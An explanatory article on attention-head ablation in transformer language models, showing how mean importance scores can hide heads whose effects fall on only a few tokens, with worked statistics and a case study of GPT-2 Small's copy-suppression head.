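# Attention heads that matter on only a few tokens, and why average importance scores miss them

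## What it means to remove an attention head and score the result

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It moves information from earlier or surrounding words to the word that the model is processing. A model has hundreds or thousands of heads. To find out which ones matter, either to understand the model or to make it cheaper to run, people usually start by switching off one head and measuring how much worse the model's predictions become on average over a lot of text. That average is the head's importance score. Many heads score near zero, but what such a score means is less clear than it looks.

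### The loss on one token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to each logit and dividing by the total, so that the results sum to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a toy example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

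The cross-entropy loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. If the text continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.443, or 0.81 nats, and if it continues with "that", the loss is 2.51 nats. Training reduces the average of these losses over a batch of text, so the usual measure of a language model is already a mean over tokens before anyone removes a head.

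### What a head computes

For every token the model carries along a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and each layer reads this vector and adds something to it. Researchers call this running representation the residual stream. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the chapter of *Speech and Language Processing* on transformers, set out what one head does with it. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To process token $i$, the head compares that token's query with the key of every token $j$ up to and including $i$, and softmax turns the comparisons into attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$:

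$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad a_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j\Big) W^O$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector (64 in the original transformer), and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. The head multiplies each value vector by its weight and sums the results. A fourth matrix $W^O$ maps this sum to the dimension of the residual stream, and the model adds the output $a_i$ to the stream. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", a head working on "it" might put most of its weight on "chicken" and "road", the two nouns the pronoun could refer to.

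Textbooks often describe an attention layer as joining its heads' outputs end to end and multiplying the result by one large matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this is equivalent to computing each head's output separately and adding the outputs. We can therefore remove one head by dropping its term from the sum, without changing what the other heads in that layer compute.

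### Taking the head out

Removing a head means replacing its output with something else. Zero ablation replaces it with a vector of zeros, mean ablation with the head's average output over a set of texts, and resample ablation with the head's output on a different, randomly chosen text. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) compares all three. It implements resample ablation by shifting the outputs along a batch of 25 texts, so that each text receives the output from another.

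*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into a mean over reference texts and a part that varies with the input. Zeroing the head deletes both parts, while mean ablation deletes only the varying part. Mean ablation is usually closer to what people want to measure, since later layers may simply rely on the mean as a fixed offset. But the mean may be a vector that the head never produces on any text. Resampling avoids this by substituting an output the head produced in another context, though this adds noise. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) replaced the outputs of whole attention layers with outputs from 15 alternative prompts and found that the effect varied a lot from one replacement to the next.

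The choice between zero and mean ablation sometimes hardly matters. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that it had identified as important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and by 36.3% with mean ablation, a gap within the spread between runs. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, describe a stranger effect on single tokens. On some tokens, a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, was pushing the correct answer up, yet zeroing the head pushed that answer up further. Zeroing had shrunk the residual stream, and the model's final normalization step, which rescales the stream to a standard size, then amplified everything left in it.

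For similar reasons, *Thinking Sparks!* treats a large zero-ablation effect only as evidence that the model needs the head when the alternative is complete removal. It still used zero ablation because mean ablation often barely separated groups of heads in its pilot runs.

### From one token to a score

Write the per-token effect of head $h$ on token $t$ as

$$d(h,t) = \text{loss on } t \text{ without } h \;-\; \text{loss on } t \text{ with } h.$$

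Suppose that in the toy case a head supplies 1.0 of the 1.2 in the logit for "all", and that removing it changes nothing else. The logit drops to 0.2, the probability of "all" falls from 0.44 to 0.23, and the loss on "all" rises from 0.81 to 1.49 nats, so $d$ is 0.67. If the next word had been "the", the same removal would have lowered the loss, because the probability that "all" loses goes to the other words, and $d$ would have been −0.33. The sign of the effect therefore depends on the next word in the text as well as on what the head does.

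Some researchers prefer KL divergence, which does not depend on the actual next token. It compares the two whole distributions, $\sum_w P(w)\ln\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$, where $P$ is the intact model's prediction and $Q$ is the prediction with the head ablated. In the toy case it is 0.11 nats. It is never negative, and it equals the average of $d$ when the next token is sampled from $P$. For tasks with a clear right and wrong answer, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the difference between the two answers' logits, partly because it detects components that work against the right answer. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) adds that taking the difference cancels anything that promotes both answers. Ordinary text has no designated wrong answer, so loss and KL divergence are the natural choices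 there.

Removing a head from a real model usually changes the outputs of other components too, so the direct and total effects differ. The total effect includes the changes in every later layer, and $d(h,t)$ is a total effect. The direct effect, as McGrath and colleagues define it, is the effect of changing the head's output while holding every other component at its value from the intact run. Because the final residual stream is a sum, one can compute how much the head directly adds to each logit without a second run, by multiplying its output by the model's output matrix with the final normalization held fixed.

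The direct and total effects can differ in either direction. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit directly, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2 because later components make up the other 0.3, an instance of self-repair. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers of a 7-billion-parameter model had large total effects and almost no direct effects. A small $d$ on some token therefore does not prove that the head did nothing there, and McGrath and colleagues warn against reading ablation results that way.

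The mean score is the average of the per-token effect over the $N$ tokens of an evaluation set:

$$\bar d(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} d(h,t)$$

The average of the per-token differences $d$ equals the difference between the average losses with and without the head. A researcher can therefore get the mean score by measuring those two averages and subtracting, without computing $d$ for each token. This is convenient and takes little computation, but it also means that a researcher can rank every head in a model without seeing any per-token effects.

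The score also depends on where in the text the head is ablated. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) replaced the outputs of selected heads with their means at all positions in 10,000 web documents, so the effect on a late token includes any damage to earlier tokens that later layers would have drawn on. The study also plotted the change in loss by position, which a single average would not show.

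### How the average became the usual score

The one-head-at-a-time experiment goes back to *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019). A review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), credits Michel and colleagues with introducing zero ablation of heads. In an English-to-French translation model, they zeroed each of the 96 heads in the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, one at a time. They scored each result with BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one. The intact model scored 36.05. Only 8 of the 96 removals changed the score significantly, and half of those raised it. The most harmful removal lowered the score by 0.53 points.

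Results were similar for BERT, a model for classifying text, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. In most layers of either model, keeping a single head and dropping the rest did little harm. The last layer connecting the translation model's encoder to its decoder was a clear exception, where keeping only the best head lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU. Michel and colleagues also checked a second test set for each model, and the effects of removing a head on the two sets correlated at above 0.5, so the few visible effects were not just noise from one small test.

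BLEU is a score for a whole test set, so this experiment had no per-token effects to inspect. To decide which heads to prune, that is, to delete for good, Michel and colleagues moved to the loss. They put a switch $\xi_h$ on each head, 1 for on and 0 for off, and defined

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|,$$

the average, over examples $x$, of how sharply the loss responds to the switch. As Michel (2020), in *Are sixteen heads really better than one?*, explains, this approximates the average absolute change in loss from removing the head. One forward and one backward pass per example give it for all heads at once, where BERT would otherwise need a separate run for each of its 144 heads. Deleting heads in order of this score, they could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's before performance suffered noticeably.

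They found the absolute value crucial because without it, examples where the head helps would cancel examples where it hurts. But they took it once per example, so gains and losses on different words within a translated sentence can still cancel, and the result is still an average over examples.

Later work used the same general method, and much of the finding has held up in newer models. When *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* zeroed five random heads of Llama-3.1-8B, performance on seven of eight tasks changed by less than 3%. Some heads, however, have effects large enough to show up in any average. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) zeroed the heads of Gemma-7B one at a time and found one in the first layer whose removal raised the loss by 79.78, while the next-largest increase was 1.68. An increase that large may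 reflect the disruption caused by the zero itself as much as the head's normal contribution.

*Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2019) studied a model that writes short summaries of news articles. Judging by where they put their attention, several of the model's heads appeared to specialize. Some put about 30% of their weight on names of people, places and the like, which make up about 10% of the tokens, and one concentrated on locations. Baan and colleagues then removed heads one by one and compared ROUGE-1, the overlap in single words between a generated summary and a reference, on 1,000 summaries. Removing the location head made no significant difference, and neither did removing any other head except one that had been explicitly trained to copy words from the article.

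They concluded that a head can look interpretable without contributing to performance. Redundancy partly explains this. After they pruned 34 of 64 heads using learned gates, with almost no loss in ROUGE, six of the remaining heads did have significant effects when removed, so some heads had evidently been compensating when others were removed. The pruning also removed the location head.

But another measurement by Baan and colleagues gives reason to doubt the flat averages. They trained the same model a second time from a different random start. The two versions scored almost identically on ROUGE-1, 38.76 and 38.81, but their scores on individual articles differed by eight points on average. The second version had no location head, and Baan and colleagues suspected that differences in specialization explained at least part of the gap. If two models can differ that much on individual articles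 and still have nearly equal averages, one head could easily matter in a few summaries without visibly changing the mean. The reference summaries are about 56 tokens long, and most of those positions don't involve a place name. So a flat average effect could mean that a head does nothing or that it acts rarely.

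## How an average hides a large effect on a few tokens

If removing a head raises the loss by $m$ nats on a fraction $p$ of tokens and changes nothing on the others, its mean score is $p \times m$. A head with a large effect on a few tokens can therefore score the same as a head with a small effect on many. For example, suppose removing head A adds 2 nats to the loss on 0.5% of tokens and nothing on the rest, while removing head B adds 0.01 nats on every token. Both heads score 0.01, since 0.005 × 2 = 0.01.

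On the tokens where head A acts, removing it divides the probability of the correct token by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so a probability of 0.5 drops to 0.07. Removing head B lowers the same probability only to 0.495. Perplexity, a common measure of language model performance, is the exponential of the mean loss, so removing either head raises it by about 1%.

Real heads are rarely this clean, but the arithmetic extends to any mixture. Sort the tokens into kinds, let $p_k$ be the fraction of tokens of kind $k$, and let $m_k$ be the average effect on that kind, its slice mean. Then

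$$\bar d(h) = \sum_k p_k\, m_k .$$

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports a measured case with nearly the same mean as heads A and B. Removing the part of several heads' output that carries information about position raised the loss by 0.0117 nats on average, while removing a random part of the same size raised it by 0.0011. The loss rose by 0.028 on tokens inside numbers, 0.016 on tokens that begin a word and 0.002 on punctuation, and it fell by 0.006 on tokens that continue a word. This is much less extreme than head A, but the average for one type of token can also hide a larger effect on a few of them. If the whole effect on numbers came from one number token in ten, the loss would rise by 0.28 nats on each of those, and the average over all number tokens would still be 0.028.

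Effects with opposite signs also cancel in the average. If removing head A lowered the loss by 0.01 nats on all the other tokens, its mean score would drop from 0.01 to 0.00005. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that most heads in the last three layers of GPT-2 Small directly harm the prediction on more than a quarter of tokens, so some cancelling is likely in practice.

The fraction $p$ also depends on the evaluation text. If head A's trigger, the condition under which it acts, covered 5% of tokens, the same head would score 0.1 instead of 0.01. Averaging over prompts has the same problem. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) studied circuits, the sets of connections between components that a model uses for a task. The usual methods score each connection by its average importance over many prompts. In GPT-2 Small, on a task of matching verbs to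 singular or plural subjects, the prompts fell into two groups according to their sentence template, and the circuits for the two groups had almost no connections in common. Averaging over both groups therefore lowers the score of a connection that matters in only one, by an amount that depends on how many prompts of each kind are included.

### What counts as a heavy tail

It is tempting to call head A's effect heavy-tailed, but in the strict sense it isn't. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, define the term by comparison with exponential distributions. A quantity $X$ is heavy-tailed if, for every $\mu > 0$,

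$$\limsup_{x \to \infty} \frac{\Pr(X > x)}{e^{-\mu x}} = \infty .$$

A random variable $X$ is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds $x$ shrinks more slowly than it would under any exponential distribution. Equivalently, the average of $e^{sX}$ is infinite for every $s > 0$. The best-known example is the Pareto distribution, where the chance of exceeding $x$ falls only as a power of $x$. It is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who found that the richest 20% of Italians owned 80% of the property.

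Head A's effect never exceeds 2 nats, so the chance of exceeding any larger value is zero and the distribution is light-tailed. No head in a real model can meet the strict definition of a heavy tail. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum text length can receive only finitely many inputs, so each head's effect has a maximum. A Pareto curve might still fit the measured effects over some range, but Nair and colleagues warn that researchers in several fields used flawed statistical methods to claim heavy tails, and that more careful analysis later refuted some of those claims.

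For attention heads, a looser definition of "heavy tail" is more useful, in which a small share of tokens carries a large share of the total effect. Head A easily meets this definition, though "sparse" is perhaps the better word for an effect that is rare but bounded.

### Measuring concentration

The most direct measure of concentration is the share of the total effect that falls on the most affected 1% or 5% of tokens. Comparing the median with the mean is even simpler. Head A's median effect is zero because it does nothing on most tokens, while head B's median equals its mean. But the median is no better than the mean as an importance score, since it is zero for any head that acts on fewer than half of the tokens. Scores based on a high quantile, or on the mean effect over the most affected tokens, are meant to avoid this.

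The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of wealth, summarizes the whole distribution in one number. Sort the absolute effects from smallest to largest, $a_{(1)} \le \dots \le a_{(N)}$. The formula that Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, give is

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{a_{(k)}}{\sum_j a_{(j)}} \cdot \frac{N - k + \frac12}{N} .$$

It is 0 when all the values are equal and close to 1 when a few tokens account for nearly all of the total. For a head with the same effect on a fraction $p$ of tokens and none elsewhere, it is $1 - p$. The table compares the two heads with a light-tailed exponential distribution and a Pareto distribution in which the top 20% of values make up 80% of the total.

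| Distribution of effects | Held by top 1% | Held by top 5% | Median ÷ mean | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.995 |
| Head B | 1% | 5% | 1 | 0 |
| Exponential | 6% | 20% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Pareto (80–20) | 53% | 66% | 0.25 | 0.76 |

Head A is more concentrated than the Pareto distribution, although only the Pareto distribution is heavy-tailed in the strict sense.

Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures of sparsity against six criteria, and only the Gini coefficient met them all. Several of the criteria make sense for tokens. The measure should stay the same if every effect is multiplied by the same factor or the whole evaluation set is duplicated, and it should rise if tokens with no effect are added. But because the Gini coefficient ignores scale, it can't serve as an importance score. A head that has an effect of 0.0002 nats on one token in 200 has the same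 coefficient as head A, so the coefficient is only informative alongside a measure of effect size.

A group of tokens' share of the net effect is meaningless when positive and negative effects nearly cancel. In the variant of head A whose removal helps slightly on all other tokens, the triggered tokens account for 200 times the net total. With absolute values, they account for about half of the total, which is a sensible description.

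### How many tokens a mean needs

A mean score is an estimate from a sample of text, and heads A and B differ greatly in how hard it is to estimate. For head B a single token is enough. Head A's effect has a standard deviation of

$$m\sqrt{p(1-p)} = 2\sqrt{0.005 \times 0.995} \approx 0.141,$$

which is 14 times its mean. The standard error, the typical error of an average over $N$ independent tokens, is this number divided by $\sqrt{N}$. With 1,000 tokens it is 0.0045, or 45% of the mean, and with 10,000 tokens it is 0.0014, or 14%. As a fraction of the mean, the standard error is roughly $1/\sqrt{pN}$, where $pN$ is the expected number of triggered tokens. The size $m$ has dropped out, so a rare effect doesn't get easier to measure in relative terms by being large. Getting the error down to 5% takes about 400 triggered tokens, which for head A means about 80,000 tokens of text.

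Rankings also become unreliable. In samples of 1,000 tokens, head A would score below head B about 44% of the time, above it about 38% of the time, and exactly the same the rest of the time.

All this assumes that the researcher kept the per-token differences, because the two average losses give the score but not the right error bar. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired differences for comparing two models on the same questions, because variation in difficulty that affects both models cancels. The same applies to a model with and without a head. For example, if the loss varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 3 nats, treating the two runs as unrelated samples of 10,000 tokens gives a standard error of 0.042, which is four times the effect and thirty times the paired standard error.

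The usual 95% interval, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, can also be misleading. For head A with 1,000 tokens, it contains the true score only about 87% of the time. Nearly all of the misses come from samples with too few triggered tokens, which make the estimated score too low.

Rarer triggers may not appear in the sample at all. If a trigger occurs once in 10,000 tokens on average, a sample of 10,000 independent tokens misses it with probability $(1 - 1/10{,}000)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$. Every measured effect is then zero, and so is the standard error, so the head appears to do nothing and the estimate appears exact. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, describe the same failure in small benchmarks, where the error bar shrinks to zero if a model answers every question correctly. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend,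 keeps a nonzero width in that case. For a trigger that never appears in 10,000 tokens, it gives an upper limit on the rate $p$ of about 4 in 10,000. It can't limit $m$, because the sample contains no tokens on which to measure the trigger's effect.

### Triggers come in clusters

Tokens in a text aren't independent, which makes the sampling problem worse. In *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, Church split each of about 78,000 Associated Press stories from 1990 into two halves. The word "hostages" appeared in the second half of 1.5% of the stories, but in 56% of those that had used it in the first half. A story had about a 0.006 chance of mentioning "Noriega" at least once. If mentions were independent, the chance of two would be about 0.006 squared, or 0.00004, but it was about 0.0045. Names and technical terms clustered much more than function words such as "except". A head triggered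 by a particular rare word, or by any repeated word, therefore tends to act many times in some documents and never in others.

Survey statisticians correct for this with Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives as

$$1 + \rho(\bar n - 1).$$

Here $\bar n$ is the average number of observations per cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between observations in the same cluster. The effective sample size is the sample size divided by the design effect. Suppose 10,000 tokens come from 20 documents of 500 tokens each, and head A's effects on tokens in the same document have a correlation of only 0.01. The design effect is about 6, so the sample gives about as much precision as 1,700 independent tokens, and the standard error rises from 14% of the mean to 35%. Clustering also makes a rare trigger easier to miss. If a trigger that averages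 once in 10,000 tokens comes in bunches of five, a sample of 10,000 tokens misses it about 82% of the time instead of 37%.

For benchmarks with groups of related questions, Miller recommends clustered standard errors. For heads, the corresponding calculation adds up the deviations from the mean within each document before squaring them:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{documents } c}\Big(\sum_{t \in c} \big(d(h,t) - \bar d(h)\big)\Big)^2}$$

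On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the ordinary one. *GYROval* notes that clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. The correction therefore needs enough documents, and the usual minimum is about 50.

Studies of circuits suggest that this kind of instability is common. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that a component's importance is a random quantity that depends on the input, and that a score is an estimate of its mean. They computed the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 Small on individual prompts and found that it varied strongly from prompt to prompt. When they redrew the prompts 100 times and repeated the search for a circuit, they got very different circuits. The method used to approximate each connection's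 effect can also contribute to the instability. Wu and colleagues saw circuits change between sets of 1,000 prompts drawn from the same 10,000, but a better approximation reduced the changes.

### Accuracy and BLEU average again

Mean loss counts the full size of every token's effect, but accuracy reduces each answer to right or wrong before averaging over questions. If removing a head makes a wrong answer even less likely to be right, or a reliably right answer slightly less reliable, accuracy may not change. Suppose the removal turns an average of 1% of answers from right to wrong and changes no others. There is then a 19% chance that no answer changes on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

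When the answer is a single token, Miller suggests scoring the probability of the correct token instead of grading a sampled answer. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly, this cuts the variance of the score by two thirds. It removes the noise from sampling answers, but the score still averages a head's effect over all questions, even if the head matters on only a few.

BLEU, a measure of translation quality, pools matching words and short word sequences over a whole test set. A head that helps the model translate one name correctly in every hundred sentences adds very few matches. So although Michel and colleagues found in 2019 that removing a single encoder head from a translation model rarely changed BLEU significantly, some of those heads may matter a good deal for particular words.

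### Spread over tokens and spread over heads

The per-token effects form a grid with a row for each head and a column for each token. Averaging along a row gives a head's mean score. Researchers sometimes then average those scores over a group of heads to see whether one type of head matters more than another. A few extreme heads can distort this group average, just as a few extreme tokens can distort a head's score. The two problems are separate, because a head whose removal does enormous damage will stand out in a list of mean scores, while head A won't.

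The clearest case is the first-layer head of Gemma-7B mentioned earlier. Removing it raises the loss by 79.78 nats, compared with 1.68 for the head with the next-largest effect. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* measured these increases on the next token after long passages of web text. A model that spread its probability evenly over Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would have a loss of only 12.5 nats, so without this head the model must assign high probability to wrong tokens.

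The study sorted Gemma-7B's 448 heads into three types by which tokens contribute most to their output. The critical head is one of 144 in its type. Its effect is large enough to give the group a mean of 0.55 nats even if the other 143 heads had no effect, but the group's actual median is close to zero.

Averages over random deletions are misleading in the same way. When the study removed a random quarter of the heads in each layer, the loss rose by between about 113 and 233 nats if the critical head was among them, and mostly by between 0.4 and 8.1 if it wasn't. A quarter of such deletions should include the critical head, so using the midpoint of each range, the average increase would be about 46 nats, far from the result of any single deletion. The study therefore kept this head in place for its main pruning comparison, which brought Gemma-7B's results back to the same scale as the other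 models'. It also recommends reporting medians alongside means. The median describes a typical head in the group much better, but it would be close to zero with or without the critical head.

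## How one head's effect is spread over tokens

Few researchers have published how much a head's effect varies from token to token. The fullest account is *Copy Suppression*, in which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied one head of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with twelve layers of twelve heads, tiny by current standards. The head is L10H7 (layer 10, head 7, both counted from zero). They used OpenWebText, a public re-creation of the web pages GPT-2 was trained on.

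### Copy suppression

After "All's fair in love and", the next word should be "war". But the earlier layers of GPT-2 Small tend to predict words that have already appeared, and here they predict a second "love". At "and", L10H7 attends to the earlier "love" and adds a vector to the residual stream that lowers the logit of "love", which shifts probability to other words, including "war". McDougall and colleagues use the term copy suppression for cases like this, where earlier layers predict a token that is already in the text and a head attends to that token and lowers its logit.

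The head's weights suggest that it can do this for almost any word. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers calculated what L10H7 would add to every logit if it attended to that token alone. In 84.7% of cases, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. They also calculated which token the head would match best if the model were predicting a given token, and in 95.7% of cases it was that same token. Many of the tokens the head fails to suppress are function words such as "of", "the" and "this". So the trigger is roughly a content word already in the text that the model is about to repeat. The head also suppresses words closely related to the one it attends to. In one example, it attends to "prisons" and lowers the logit of "prison".

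### Half of the effect on 5% of tokens

Removing L10H7 barely changes the average loss on OpenWebText. A chart in *Copy Suppression* shows the average loss with different parts of the head's effect removed. Its axis runs only from 3.030 to 3.044 nats, so removing the head raises the average loss by around 0.01 nats, the same as for the invented heads A and B. A footnote gives the head's average direct effect as more than 0.05 nats, which doesn't fit the chart, so 0.01 is only a rough figure.

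The researchers then looked for the tokens where replacing L10H7's output with its mean raised the loss most. The top 5% of tokens accounted for half of the head's loss-reducing effect. The top 5% hold 20% of the total in an exponential distribution and 66% in the 80–20 Pareto distribution, so L10H7 falls between the two. Its effect is much more concentrated than that of head B, which has the same effect on every token, and much less concentrated than that of head A, whose entire effect falls on one token in 200.

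If a head's effect averages 0.01 nats per token and half of the total falls on 5% of tokens, the effect on those tokens averages 0.1 nats, enough to lower a probability of 0.5 to 0.45. The effect on the other 95% would average about 0.005 nats. The wording doesn't specify whether "half" refers to the net effect or only to the gains. If the gains averaged 0.03 nats over all tokens and the harms 0.02, the net effect would still be 0.01, but half of the gains, concentrated in the top 5% of tokens, would average 0.3 nats per token.

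To see what the head was doing on these tokens, the researchers took a sample from the top 5% and checked each one for copy suppression. A token counted if it met three conditions:

- A word from the text was among the model's ten likeliest predictions just before L10H7.
- That word was one of the two tokens the head attended to most.
- That word was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

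Eighty percent of the sample passed. In one example, the text mentions Adobe users who picked easy-to-guess Adobe "passwords". After the second "Adobe", where the next word should be "passwords", L10H7 suppresses the prediction of a third "Adobe".

The other half of the head's effect comes from tokens outside the top 5%, where the head changes the prediction only slightly. This sample doesn't include those tokens.

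### How much copy suppression explains

For a figure that covers all tokens, the researchers designed an ablation that deletes everything L10H7 does except copy suppression. Of the earlier tokens in the text, it keeps the head's output only from the 5% that the model most expects to come next. From each of those it keeps only the part that lowers that token's own logit. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is then

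$$1 - \frac{\bar D_{\text{partial}}}{\bar D_{\text{mean}}},$$

where $\bar D_{\text{mean}}$ is the average KL divergence from the intact model after mean-ablating the head's direct effect, and $\bar D_{\text{partial}}$ is the same average for the partial ablation. The result was 76.9%.

This is a ratio of two averages, so the tokens with large effects dominate it. Copy suppression accounts for about three quarters of the total effect, but that doesn't mean the head performs copy suppression on three quarters of tokens. The researchers also sorted tokens into 100 equal groups by how far mean ablation moved the prediction, and plotted both divergences for each group. Copy suppression explained a larger share of the effect in groups where the effect was larger, reaching 88.1% in the top group.

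The answer also depends on how one measures the effect:

| Measure of the head's effect | Explained over all tokens | Explained in the most affected 1% |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 76.9% | 88.1% |
| Net change in loss | 82% | not reported |
| Absolute change in loss | 45% | 73.3% |

The 82% and 45% differ because the changes that copy suppression fails to explain go in both directions, so they partly cancel in the net figure but all count in the absolute one. The 73.3% in the last column suggests that much of the unexplained change is on tokens where the head has only a small effect. KL divergence misses some of these changes, because when the head lowers an already tiny probability for the correct token, the loss changes but the predicted distribution hardly does.

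The 76.9% is limited evidence of copy suppression because the test is not very specific to it. When McDougall and colleagues tried the same kinds of ablation on other heads in the last three layers, many also kept more than half of their effect, although L10H7 kept the most.

A stricter test, which computed the head's attention using only how strongly the model was predicting each earlier token, preserved less of the effect, just 25%. Including related words and fitting an adjustment for each token raised this to 61%. With that version, the prediction differed from the intact model's by 0.1 nats or more on only 57 of 6,000 tokens. On 39 of those 57, the head was attending mostly to a capitalized word, far more often than expected by chance. The researchers suspect that the head was still doing copy suppression there, on names, and that the test missed it.

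### Useful heads do harm on many tokens

L10H7's effect on the loss is nearly symmetric around zero. It worsens the prediction on almost as many tokens as it improves it on, and it lowers the average loss only because the total improvement is slightly larger than the total harm.

Some of this harm is unavoidable for a head that suppresses guesses, because the guesses are sometimes right. Suppose that in a certain kind of context the next word repeats an earlier one 30% of the time. The model gives the repeated word a probability of 0.5 without the head and the correct 0.3 with it. Removing the head raises the loss by ln(0.7/0.5), or 0.34 nats, when another word comes next, and lowers it by ln(0.5/0.3), or 0.51 nats, when the repeated word does. On average the loss rises by 0.08 nats, so the head is useful, even though it does harm on 30% of the tokens where it acts and the harm on each of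 those is larger than the gain on each of the others.

Some evidence suggests that L10H7 works like this. GPT-2 Small is overconfident on balance, meaning its confident predictions come true less often than their probabilities imply. According to *Copy Suppression*, most heads make it more overconfident, while L10H7 makes it less so.

McDougall and colleagues also write that removing the head's direct effect pushes the model from overconfident to underconfident on balance. This conflicts with their earlier claim that the head reduces overconfidence, since removing such a head should make the model more overconfident. The earlier claim fits the mechanism better.

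L10H7 isn't unusual in this, since most heads in the last three layers do direct harm on more than a quarter of tokens. Two heads, L8H10 and L9H5, do so on more than half of tokens, even though their average direct effect is beneficial. Their median and mean effects therefore have opposite signs, and a researcher who looked at a typical token would conclude that the model does better without them.

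### When later layers make up for a missing head

Copy suppression also affects what happens when a researcher removes some other head. For example, a sentence might say that John and Mary went shopping and then break off after "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", where the next word should be "John". Three heads in layers 9 and 10 of GPT-2 Small copy "John" to the output, and L10H7 and another suppressing head, L11H10, push it back down a little. If a researcher removes the three copying heads, the two suppressing heads push "John" down less because there is less to suppress, which makes up for part of the loss. *Copy Suppression* attributes 39% of the self-repair on this task to these two heads.

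Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair on ordinary text, one head at a time, in models including the open Pythia family, GPT-2 and Llama-7B. They used up to a million tokens per model. For each head and token they measured the direct effect on the correct token's logit, then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured how the logit changed. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

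where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. For the head described earlier, with a direct effect of 0.5 and a fall in the logit of only 0.2, this gives −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found that large direct effects are sparse, so they measured each head's self-repair on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. Averaging over all tokens would mostly have measured noise. They don't report what share of a head's total direct effect falls on those tokens, so the result supports the general picture that large effects are rare, but can't be compared directly with the 50% figure for L10H7. They call a direct effect "significant" above about 1 logit, and direct effects occasionally reach 4 logits.

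Selecting the tokens with the highest direct effects would leave out most of the cases where L10H7 helps. This head helps by lowering the logit of a wrong word, which does almost nothing to the logit of the right one. Its direct effect on the correct token is large mainly when it suppresses a word that does come next, and then the effect is negative.

### Why self-repair varies from token to token

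Some self-repair happens even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, which have no later attention or feed-forward layer to compensate for them. The only thing left is LayerNorm, the final normalization step. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, as in the Pythia-160M example earlier, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and amplifies the rest. If $S$ is the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it, the change in the correct token's logit is

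$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

A small change in the divisor can offset much of a head's direct effect. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The rescaling also raises competing tokens' logits, so its effect on the loss depends on how far ahead the correct token was. It widens a 10-logit lead by 0.2 but leaves a tie unchanged. A head can therefore have the same direct effect on two tokens but lose different amounts of it to self-repair.

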